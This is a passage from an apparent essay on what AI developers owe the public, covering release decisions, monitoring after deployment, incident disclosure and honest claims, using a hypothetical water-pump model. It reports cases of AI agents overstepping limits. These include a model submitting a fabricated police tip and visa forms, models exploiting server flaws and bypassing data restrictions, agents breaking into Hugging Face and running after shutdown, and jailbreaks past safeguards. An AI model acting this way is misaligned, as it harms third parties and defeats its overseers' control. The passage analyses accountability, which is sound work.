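| Open weights | 2,000 | 1.5% | 30 | +10 |

If Calder publishes the weights, there are 30 break-ins, but 20 would have happened anyway, so the marginal risk is 10. Calder should also compare its options with each other. Open weights lead to 18 more break-ins than the hosted service. The partners-only release leads to three more than the hosted service, despite looking cautious, because small water companies don't get help with repairs. With different numbers, any of the options could be safest, so a developer that calls one safest needs to estimate the effect on defenders as well as attackers.

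The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about marginal risk. Amazon researchers got around its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that Amazon's technique added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and another technique might give attackers access to abilities that weaker models lack.

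Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if governments recalled models over such narrow findings, no leading developer could release anything new. That is probably true, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It is a good objection to demanding perfect safeguards, but the government could still reasonably want time to check whether a particular finding was narrow. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and fair.

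Marginal risk can also make a gradual increase in danger look harmless. Suppose five developers publish models one after another, and each adds ten break-ins a year. Each can truthfully say that it added only ten, but the total has risen from 20 to 70. AI often improves in small steps, so the problem is a realistic one. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, one researcher mocked it by pointing out that the model beat the previous best by only 0.8 on a standard measure. Developers should therefore also compare the current danger with a fixed earlier date, so that each new release doesn't become part of the next one's excuse. (Whether a developer may argue that someone else would release the model anyway is a question for a later section.)

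### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Open weights let researchers examine a model without asking its developer, and many people looking independently will find things that a company's staff miss. Zellers's team, for instance, adapted Grover to detect the kind of fake news it generated. Open release also helps competition. Seger and colleagues credit thirty years of open-source software with lower costs, faster innovation and less monopoly power. A small firm like Pumpwise could build on an open model without paying Calder or fearing that Calder would cut it off.

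Events in 2026 strengthened the argument about power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos from the start, while smaller security firms had to compete without it. Governments gain power too. One American order took Fable 5 away from customers worldwide in an evening. If the model had been open, anyone with a copy could have kept using it. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

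Those who favour restricting release argue that openness is riskier for models than for ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can usually fix it and users can install the fix, so openness tends to help defenders. Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models became more capable, because flaws in models are harder to fix and attackers can remove the safeguards. In 2023 they thought that models had arguably not reached the level needed for the most extreme risks, but that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

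Mythos fits that prediction for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the model finds flaws so quickly that the slow part of the work is now checking, reporting and repairing them. If attackers and defenders got such a model on the same day, attackers would need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders would have to repair them all. A head start would therefore help defenders a lot, and releasing open weights can't give them one.

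Researchers can study a model without its being released to the public, which weakens the research argument for openness. Shevlane asked Zellers whether the world would be safer if someone gave the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers said he obviously wouldn't give everyone machine guns, but would make them available to researchers. Seger and colleagues likewise recommend special access for researchers and auditors.

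This doesn't answer the argument about power, because whoever grants special access can also refuse it. Seger and colleagues suggest democratic oversight of such decisions, but the Fable 5 order shows that a government can intervene abruptly and explain its decision poorly. For most models, the concern about power is a good reason to publish the weights. It doesn't justify publishing a model that could cause a disaster before defenders have time to prepare, although the developer should be willing to publish it later if the danger passes.

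### What a refusal has to show

Refusing to release a useful model also harms people, though they are harder to identify than forty flooded households. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos after the June expansion. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first few partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but a town's water company would never qualify that way, even though it probably has no staff who could find the faults without help.

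Safeguards can withhold a model's abilities from people who have access to it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers work about ten times faster on parts of drug design. Yet a biologist who asked Fable 5 for similar help at its launch would usually have got an answer from a weaker model. If that slowed the development of a treatment, some patients will wait longer for it without ever knowing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a later update substantially reduced how many harmless biology requests the safeguards caught.

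A developer that refuses to release a model should therefore name the danger and let outsiders check the evidence for it. It should show that existing tools don't already pose the same danger, and that a narrower restriction, such as sharing only the model's repairs, wouldn't be enough. It also owes people an explanation of how it will use the time and what would change its mind. Otherwise, a temporary refusal can easily become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

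In 2019, OpenAI had a plausible danger in mind, but too few people were studying it. Anthropic handled Mythos better for two reasons. Its partners used the delay to find thousands of flaws, and Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to offer similar models widely once it had better safeguards. Anthropic was less clear about how it decided those safeguards were ready.

The developer's own use of the model needs the same justification. Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work while the public had no access. That may be safe, since a company can supervise its staff more closely than millions of strangers, but it also gives the company an advantage over its competitors and customers. If Calder told water companies that Osier was too dangerous for them while using it to win software contracts, the water companies would have good reason to ask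 whom the refusal protected.

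## What do developers owe once a model is in use?

Suppose Calder had run every test its researcher asked for and then released Osier as a hosted service with good safeguards. Calder would still know only how Osier behaved on a spare pump in a closed network. Pumpwise and its customers decided later what to connect Osier to, and Calder could learn how Osier behaved in those systems only by continuing to monitor it.

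### Why tests before release aren't enough

People can get more out of a model without retraining it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" and argue that these gains make it harder for a developer to find out in advance what its model will be able to do. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at GovAI.

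Some gains come from giving a model more computing power while it works, so that it can reason for longer or try more often. In Calder's imagined test, Osier took over a pump once in 20 attempts. If its true success rate is 5%, an intruder who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 100 has a more than 99% chance. Goemans and colleagues report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

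The software around a model also affects what it can do. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools for reading and debugging code, and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Once someone has worked out a method like this, others can copy it easily.

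A customer may also have something the developer lacks, such as secret data or special equipment. A water company could give Osier maps of its pipes, and a government could give it a list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly estimate how much these assets add, because their owners keep them secret.

Wide adoption creates risks that no test of a single copy would reveal. An engineer who tends to set pressure limits too high causes a problem for one town, but if Osier has the same tendency and a thousand water companies use it, they all have the problem at once. Models that keep learning while in use could also lose some of their safety training, although most current models don't learn this way.

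The main objection is that the model still limits what outsiders can build with it. Most of their impressive systems use models at or near the frontier, so a developer that tests its best model carefully will catch most of the danger. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing the model remains necessary, but reply that even if the best possible performance stays the same, cheaper methods let more people get close to it. This reply is convincing for Osier because Calder's threshold depended partly on how many people might attempt a takeover.

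One proposal is that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. This estimate will change as methods improve, so developers should follow benchmarks, code-sharing sites and social media for new methods, and retest their released models when one appears.

### From noticing a problem to publishing it

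Suppose that a month before the flood, an engineer at another water company sees Osier raise a pressure limit and reverses the change in time. Calder's first duty is to notice the incident. The engineer may never mention it, so Calder needs an easy way for customers to report problems and someone to read the reports. It can also have software search the record of Osier's actions for changes to safety limits.

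Calder should then *stop the harm*, even before it understands the cause. That afternoon, it could block Osier from changing any customer's pressure limits. Some customers would complain, but Calder could lift the block later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard for the company's own tests. A classifier watches for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

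*Telling those affected* is hard because Calder knows Pumpwise but may not know which towns Pumpwise serves. Calder should warn Pumpwise and ask it to confirm that the warning reached every water company. With that warning, the night engineer would probably have checked the pressure limit before approving the repair.

Calder should also *tell the authorities*. A water regulator can warn companies that Calder has never heard of, and may know of similar failures with other products. It can also disagree with Calder about how serious the problem is, which is valuable because Calder would prefer the problem to be minor.

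Calder can then *correct the model* by retraining Osier or changing its instructions, and should keep the block in place until it has tested the correction. Finally, it should *publish what it learned*, because another developer may have trained a model on the same archive of old control programs and would otherwise discover the problem only after another flood.

A developer can do far less of this after publishing a model's weights.

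| Duty | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice harm | Search records of use, within the limits of users' privacy | Rely on complaints and public discussion |
| Stop it | Block an action, close an account or switch the model off | Stop distributing the model, without reaching existing copies |
| Tell those affected | Contact customers, who may have to pass the warning on | Publish a warning that some users won't see |
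| Tell the authorities | Report the incident and supply records | Report the weakness, usually without knowing who uses the model |
| Correct the model | Replace it for everybody | Offer a new version that users can ignore |
| Publish what it learned | Possible, but outsiders can't examine the model for themselves | Possible, and outsiders can check the account against the model |

Calder can't have a duty to close an account that doesn't exist. But it would know before publishing Osier's weights that it was giving up the ability to correct most mistakes, so it would have to do more of the work in advance. (A later section asks how far a developer answers for what others do to its model.)

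### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. These actions should have been comparatively easy to notice, because Anthropic was running the models itself, held the records and had no customer's privacy to protect.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went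 to spam folder*, 2026), and nobody investigated it.

A model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete. A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

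Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports, and told the State Department the next day. The police called the delay unacceptable.

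Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. In September, Anthropic reported a wide search of its records, which may have missed the tip or classified it as too minor to mention. Either way, Anthropic had let a model act on live websites without a reliable way to notice what the model was submitting.

The nine days between finding the tip and telling the police are harder to excuse. In July, Anthropic had contacted the affected organisations within three days of identifying its models' break-ins. It may have needed time to work out what had happened with the tip, but it could have sent the police a short message telling them to ignore it before it had a full explanation.

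Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The cases also included models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic is probably right about the impact, but the police were lucky that a filter caught the tip. If a detective had read it, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The response is appropriately broad, but it came months late.

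### The White House order

On 9 October the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. President Trump formed the task force after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force's statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, calls the process "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

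The order is right to require disclosure to the people affected and the public as well as the government. But the statement names no penalty and doesn't define an incident. Osier presumably gives somebody a wrong answer every minute, and a government that received a report of each one would soon stop reading the reports. The word "immediately" is also unclear, since a company may suspect a problem days before it can confirm one. A reasonable reading would require a short notice within a day or two and the details later.

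A week later the task force held its first official meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. (Some existing laws set deadlines for such reports, as a later section explains.)

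Requiring companies to report what they find can discourage them from looking. Anthropic searched its own records, told the government and received a public rebuke. A developer that never checked what its agents were doing would have had nothing to disclose. The task force would do better to require monitoring too, and to be more lenient with companies that report their own failures than with those that wait for someone else to discover them.

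### When should a developer call the police?

Anthropic had to report what its own model had done. Developers face a harder choice when a user seems dangerous. OpenAI faced that choice before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the shooter's ChatGPT account since June 2025. Its automated system had flagged conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

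OpenAI said the conversations had not met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also said it had to consider users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

In late February OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since loosened its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones. The new criteria allowed for the possibility that somebody planning violence would not tell a chatbot the target, method and time. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and, because the shooter had opened a second account, better detection of people who return after a ban. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

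Hindsight makes it easy to judge OpenAI unfairly. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the attack was not imminent in June 2025 in any ordinary sense. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented it. Many people write violent fiction or say frightening things when they are miserable, and the employees had to decide without knowing whether this user would attack anyone.

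Even so, the old standard required OpenAI to make a judgment it was badly placed to make. It had the conversations but knew little about the shooter's life. The police had visited the family's home over mental-health concerns and had once taken guns from it, which they later returned. Neither OpenAI nor the police had all the information, and only the police could lawfully act on it. When a threat is serious and credible, it makes little sense to wait until the user mentions a date before alerting the police.

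Closing the account was also a weak response. It did nothing to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and it did little to restrict the shooter, who had a second account. A company that considers a user too dangerous to keep as a customer should at least ask whether somebody else needs to know. That could sometimes be a crisis service, which may help a distressed person more than an armed officer would.

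### The power to watch users

Requiring a company to watch for misuse also gives it the power to monitor its users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, often because they don't want to tell a person. If they expect the company to report them, some will stop asking for help, including people with violent thoughts whom a chatbot might have persuaded to talk to a doctor. Developers also operate in many countries, and in some of them the police would be more interested in finding dissidents than in preventing murders.

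Mistakes are unavoidable, even with software that seems accurate, because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its software flags 90 of those 100, along with one in every 1,000 of the others. That produces about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 harmless people flagged for each dangerous one. Suppose trained staff then review every flag, clear 99% of the harmless people and keep 80 of the 90 dangerous ones. The company would still report about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one, and its staff would have read the private conversations of roughly 100,000 people.

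*Automated flags* protect privacy better than having staff browse conversations, because no person reads anything until software flags it. Goemans and colleagues discuss a version for cloud companies, in which a system keeps and inspects particular records only after a very precise filter detects a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They would combine this with other signals, such as a sudden jump in computing use, and consider whether a verified customer has a legitimate reason. This could work for hacking, where an attacker may need a lot of computing, but it would have done little at Tumbler Ridge, since a person can describe a shooting in a few ordinary messages. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable, even with techniques that protect privacy.

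With a *high threshold*, fewer innocent people have their conversations read. In the invented example, stricter software might flag only one in 100,000 harmless users, or about 1,000 people, but miss half of the dangerous ones. The better threshold depends on what the company does after a conversation is flagged. It can use a fairly low threshold for showing someone a helpline number, a higher one for letting an employee read the conversation, and the highest for calling the police. OpenAI's original standard for a referral was high in the wrong respect, because it required the danger to be imminent when it could have required strong evidence of intent.

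*Outside review* addresses a problem that better software can't solve: the company decides whom to watch and then judges its own decisions. An independent panel could examine a sample of cases each year, including those in which the company decided not to call the police. It could also check that the company doesn't use safety records for advertising or hand them to governments looking for their critics. A panel would be too slow to approve an urgent call, but it could review the call afterwards. When staff disagree and there is no immediate danger, the company could consult the panel first.

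The best arrangement is probably for automated systems to flag conversations first, trained staff to review the few serious cases, and an outside panel to check the staff's decisions. Users should know in advance what kinds of conversation can lead to a report, even if the company keeps the exact triggers secret. The panel should publish how many people the company reported and how many of those reports were mistaken.

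Some people will still not want a company to have this power. They can run an open-weight model on their own computer and keep their conversations private. Someone planning an attack can do the same, so no monitoring system will catch everyone.

Calder has an easier task than OpenAI, because most of what it needs to know about Osier concerns pumps. It can record every change to a pressure limit without keeping the night engineer's conversations, and that record would have been enough to reveal the problem before the flood.

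## What do developers owe the public in what they say about a model?

The town's water company never tested Osier. It knew only what Pumpwise had told it, and Pumpwise's information came mostly from Calder's launch announcement. Customers, investors, regulators and other researchers act on what a developer tells them about its model, and few of them can check whether it's true. The developer also uses the launch announcement to claim credit, which gives it a reason to exaggerate to the people who rely on what it says.

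### Four duties

*Accuracy* means claiming only what the test supports. Osier found thirty-six of the forty faults that Calder's own researchers had planted in one pump program. That result would not support an announcement that Osier finds 90% of the faults in industrial software, and a water company that believed the announcement might stop paying for inspections.

Calder should also *disclose the cost and the human help*. If Osier needed $20,000 of computing and a researcher pointed it to the right files, a small water company can't expect the same result. The cost should include failed attempts, because a developer that tries its model on a hundred problems and announces only the one it solved makes the model look much more reliable than it is.

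Crediting earlier work is fair to the people who did it and helps everyone else understand the result. If Calder said that Osier had learned from a university's archive of old control programs, engineers would know to be careful when using Osier on newer pumps.

Finally, Calder owes *equal candour about failures*, which means reporting them as promptly and prominently as its successes. Someone who hears only about the successes will overestimate Osier, even if everything Calder publishes is true.

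Exaggeration by developers does harm even when everyone expects it and discounts what companies say. People who can't check a claim don't know how much to discount it, and they will discount an honest developer's claims as well.

### How OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

For about 90 years, mathematicians wondered whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smoothly flowing fluid to "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. As Quanta Magazine explains, most recent attempts relied on computer simulations. Luis Martínez-Zoroa found a way to work without them in a 2021 dissertation supervised by Diego Córdoba. The two combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the force they applied to the fluid was not smooth, and the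 Millennium Prize rules require a smooth one.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge set out to remove this defect, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. They had a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force by 15 August 2026, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). A week later they verified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The models' English explanation was barely readable, Scientific American reports, so the pair began rewriting it before publishing anything.

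On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had started training a new model four days earlier, and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems. Staff told some groups of AI agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can blow up. Nearly 100 agents first solved an Euler problem with no outside force, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

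On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already on sale, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The proof shows that a fluid at rest can blow up in a finite time under a smooth force. This resolves the problem by satisfying one of its official versions, but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no force.

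Buckmaster announced the pair's results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own about twelve hours later. The pair had posted Lean files that anyone could check, as the technology news site TNW pointed out. OpenAI first told reporters about its result on a press call, before outsiders could see the proof. It then published a paper and its own Lean files, with a narrower claim than it had announced, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

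OpenAI described the result accurately in its written account, specifying which version of the problem the agents had solved and explaining that no real fluid can move infinitely fast. Some of the press went further. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, called the equations "fatally flawed", although engineers can still use them as before.

OpenAI also disclosed a lot about the resources it used. It published the number of agents, hours, messages and tokens, and its executives gave reporters a rough cost, as Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

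OpenAI was less consistent about human help. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its researchers, told Alpöge in a private message that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". But in its published account, OpenAI describes staff choosing the problems, moving the agents around and passing ideas between them. Bubeck later explained that nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both descriptions can be true, but anyone who heard only "very little human input" would expect the model to produce such a proof without a team managing it.

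Credit to earlier work was the weakest part of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. But the main text of the announcement names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, even though both teams relied heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said in his own announcement that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

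### What the two sides dispute

Buckmaster and Bubeck spoke on 6 September, before either side had published. Each has since described their conversations, and TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts.

| Question | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI look for a blow-up caused by a force? | It heard about the pair's progress and turned to an approach that few others were trying | Different groups of agents tried every version of the problem, and nobody saw the pair's work |
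| What did Bubeck want for Alpöge? | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author | Bubeck objected only to an Anthropic employee writing up OpenAI's own proof |
| Did Bubeck threaten Buckmaster? | Yes, by asking why he would ruin his career by going public | No, but Bubeck apologised for the wording and says he took it back at once |
| Was the pair's work independent of Anthropic? | Yes, it was a private collaboration | Not entirely, because the pair had used internal Anthropic models |

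Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and the team had acted with integrity and generosity. No independent inquiry has examined either person's recollection of the phone call, and outsiders have no good way to tell which is accurate.

The proofs themselves don't settle the first question either. Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. One would expect this if OpenAI had copied them, but also if both teams had started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. OpenAI admits that a rumour about the pair's work prompted its effort. Knowing that a famous problem may be within reach helps a company decide whether to spend millions of dollars on it. OpenAI was right to disclose the rumour because it was part of how the company got the result, even though acting on a rumour isn't plagiarism.

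The question about user data matters to many more people. Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them, and says he got no answer. OpenAI's first statement left open the possibility that the model had benefited indirectly from de-identified data. A day later, the company told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

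These two statements are compatible. The stronger one covers two months, which includes the pair's breakthrough in August but not the earlier part of their work, which had gone on for about a year. The public also has to take OpenAI's word for it, because OpenAI has not released the agents' full logs or the materials from its investigation. OpenAI could let an independent auditor examine both without publishing anybody's private work. It owes this to other scientists as well as to Buckmaster and Alpöge. As Mills observes, OpenAI sells research tools to scientists and can also spend vastly more than they can to reach the same discovery first. Scientists deciding whether to type an unpublished idea into Codex need better evidence than OpenAI's own statements.

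### What mathematicians asked for

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, reproduced in full in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that solving problems is mainly a way to reach understanding, but that AI companies pursue solutions as a benchmark. They said companies often rush to announce results without taking the time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. By 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

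Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of it but thought it treated understanding as the one correct goal. Many mathematicians, including Gowers, care more about solving problems and see understanding as a means to that. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Proofs and Prompts* that the medallists' objections would look worse over time. Mathematicians already accept some human proofs that run to thousands of pages and that no individual can fully absorb.

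These are good objections to the declaration's account of what mathematics is for. They don't weaken its complaint about rushed announcements, because someone who cares only about solutions still wants to know who found them and how.

OpenAI's best defence, which it gave as a reason for announcing the result, is that the public should know quickly how capable AI has become. Keeping such a model secret for a year while polishing a paper would have been worrying, but OpenAI could have published the proof and the Lean files before calling reporters. The rush also made the competing work worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on their papers, but published early because news of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop".

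Mathematicians had told companies what they expected three months earlier. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, came out of a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The working group that wrote it asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet, at minimum, the standards mathematicians expect of each other:

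- disclosing which AI tools and how much computing they used
- finding and crediting the sources that made a result possible, and admitting it where they can't
- having human authors take responsibility for the proof and its citations
- publishing in peer-reviewed journals or books, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement
- leaving employees and contributors free to speak openly about company policy

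OpenAI disclosed its computing well but credited its sources poorly. Peer review is the hardest item to insist on. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet, and that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish, in a peer-reviewed journal, the methods behind a system it had announced in 2024. The public can't wait that long to hear what AI can do. Lean now provides much of the assurance that a proof is correct, though people still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. An expert can then concentrate on what is new in the proof and whose ideas it uses.

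Nobody can force a company to follow the Leiden Declaration, but companies want mathematicians' approval. Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before. In September he expressed mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement", as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The same week, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticised the company. Mathematicians could probably get proper attribution more often by making it a condition of their cooperation.

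### The lattice results

Anthropic handled another mathematical result more carefully. On 30 November 2026 it published four papers by an internal Claude model about lattice cryptography, which is meant to keep data secret even from quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

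Banks, governments and software companies are moving to this kind of encryption. They urgently needed to know whether to stop, and they couldn't learn that from a correct proof. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, answered the question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published alongside the papers. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two American standards the panel considered. The panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue the move.

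The US standards agency, NIST, said three days later that it was still confident in its standards. Officials were urging a faster switch that week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, so people could easily have confused those discoveries with the attack. The panel's advice was also more useful than the same advice from Anthropic would have been. Anthropic gains prestige if the attack sounds dramatic and avoids criticism if it sounds harmless, so nobody would have known whether to trust its reassurance.

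The Navier–Stokes result required much less of the public, because it had no immediate practical consequences. Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe the proof, and OpenAI's Lean files helped them decide. But researchers who study fluids also needed to know which ideas were new and what was left to work on. They had to piece this together from competing posts by people accusing each other of bad behaviour.

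OpenAI needed a panel less than Anthropic did, and it had offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint release. Still, it could have asked two experts on fluid equations to write a page on how the proof related to earlier work. They would almost certainly have named Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and this would have delayed the release by a few days at most.

### "We" and "rogue agents"

When something goes wrong, the developer also has to say who did what. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to companies describing the break-in at Hugging Face as the work of "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" agents. It argues that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, so investigators should start with those people's decisions.

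Their timeline supports them. OpenAI resumed its tests in July, just after agents had gained administrator-level control of one of the company's internal tools. After tracing the break-in to its own models, it took three more days to shut down the research models, and it found a last one still running on 29 July. The staff had chosen for weeks to let the tests continue, but someone who hears about "rogue agents" will probably imagine staff struggling to stop them.

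OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement credits the agents with the proof and describes the researchers as surprised by them. This is a counterexample to the broader charge that companies say "we" about their successes and "the agents" about their failures. But crediting agents with a proof advertises what OpenAI sells, whereas attributing a break-in to agents can make OpenAI look like a bystander.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies. They found that the companies spread responsibility widely among themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who was accountable. This makes the charge more believable, but De and colleagues studied how companies present safety in general, not how they explain a particular accident.

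A developer can describe its model's behaviour accurately and still be fully responsible for it, which is the best reply to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If a carmaker announces that its brakes fail in cold weather, it is describing the car, and no one takes this as an excuse. Outsiders need such descriptions because another developer that trains its models in a similar way may have the same problem, and a better firewall won't change what the models try to do.

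An explanation that focuses on the company's procedures can also be the convenient one, as Anthropic's first account of its own models' break-ins was.

"Misaligned" is a fair description when tests support it, but "rogue" is usually a bad one because it suggests that the model escaped its developer's authority and that the developer is therefore not to blame. Whichever word a company uses, it should describe its own decisions in the same account. For example, OpenAI could have written that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that its staff had seen agents get out weeks earlier and had let the tests continue.

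OpenAI eventually published most of the facts needed for that sentence. Its staff discussed the agents' earliest activity at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and much of the timeline that Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues use against the company comes from its own disclosures. OpenAI deserves some credit for that. But Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also point out that the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals make it harder to trust that employees would correct an incomplete account.

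### Are warnings of danger candour or promotion?

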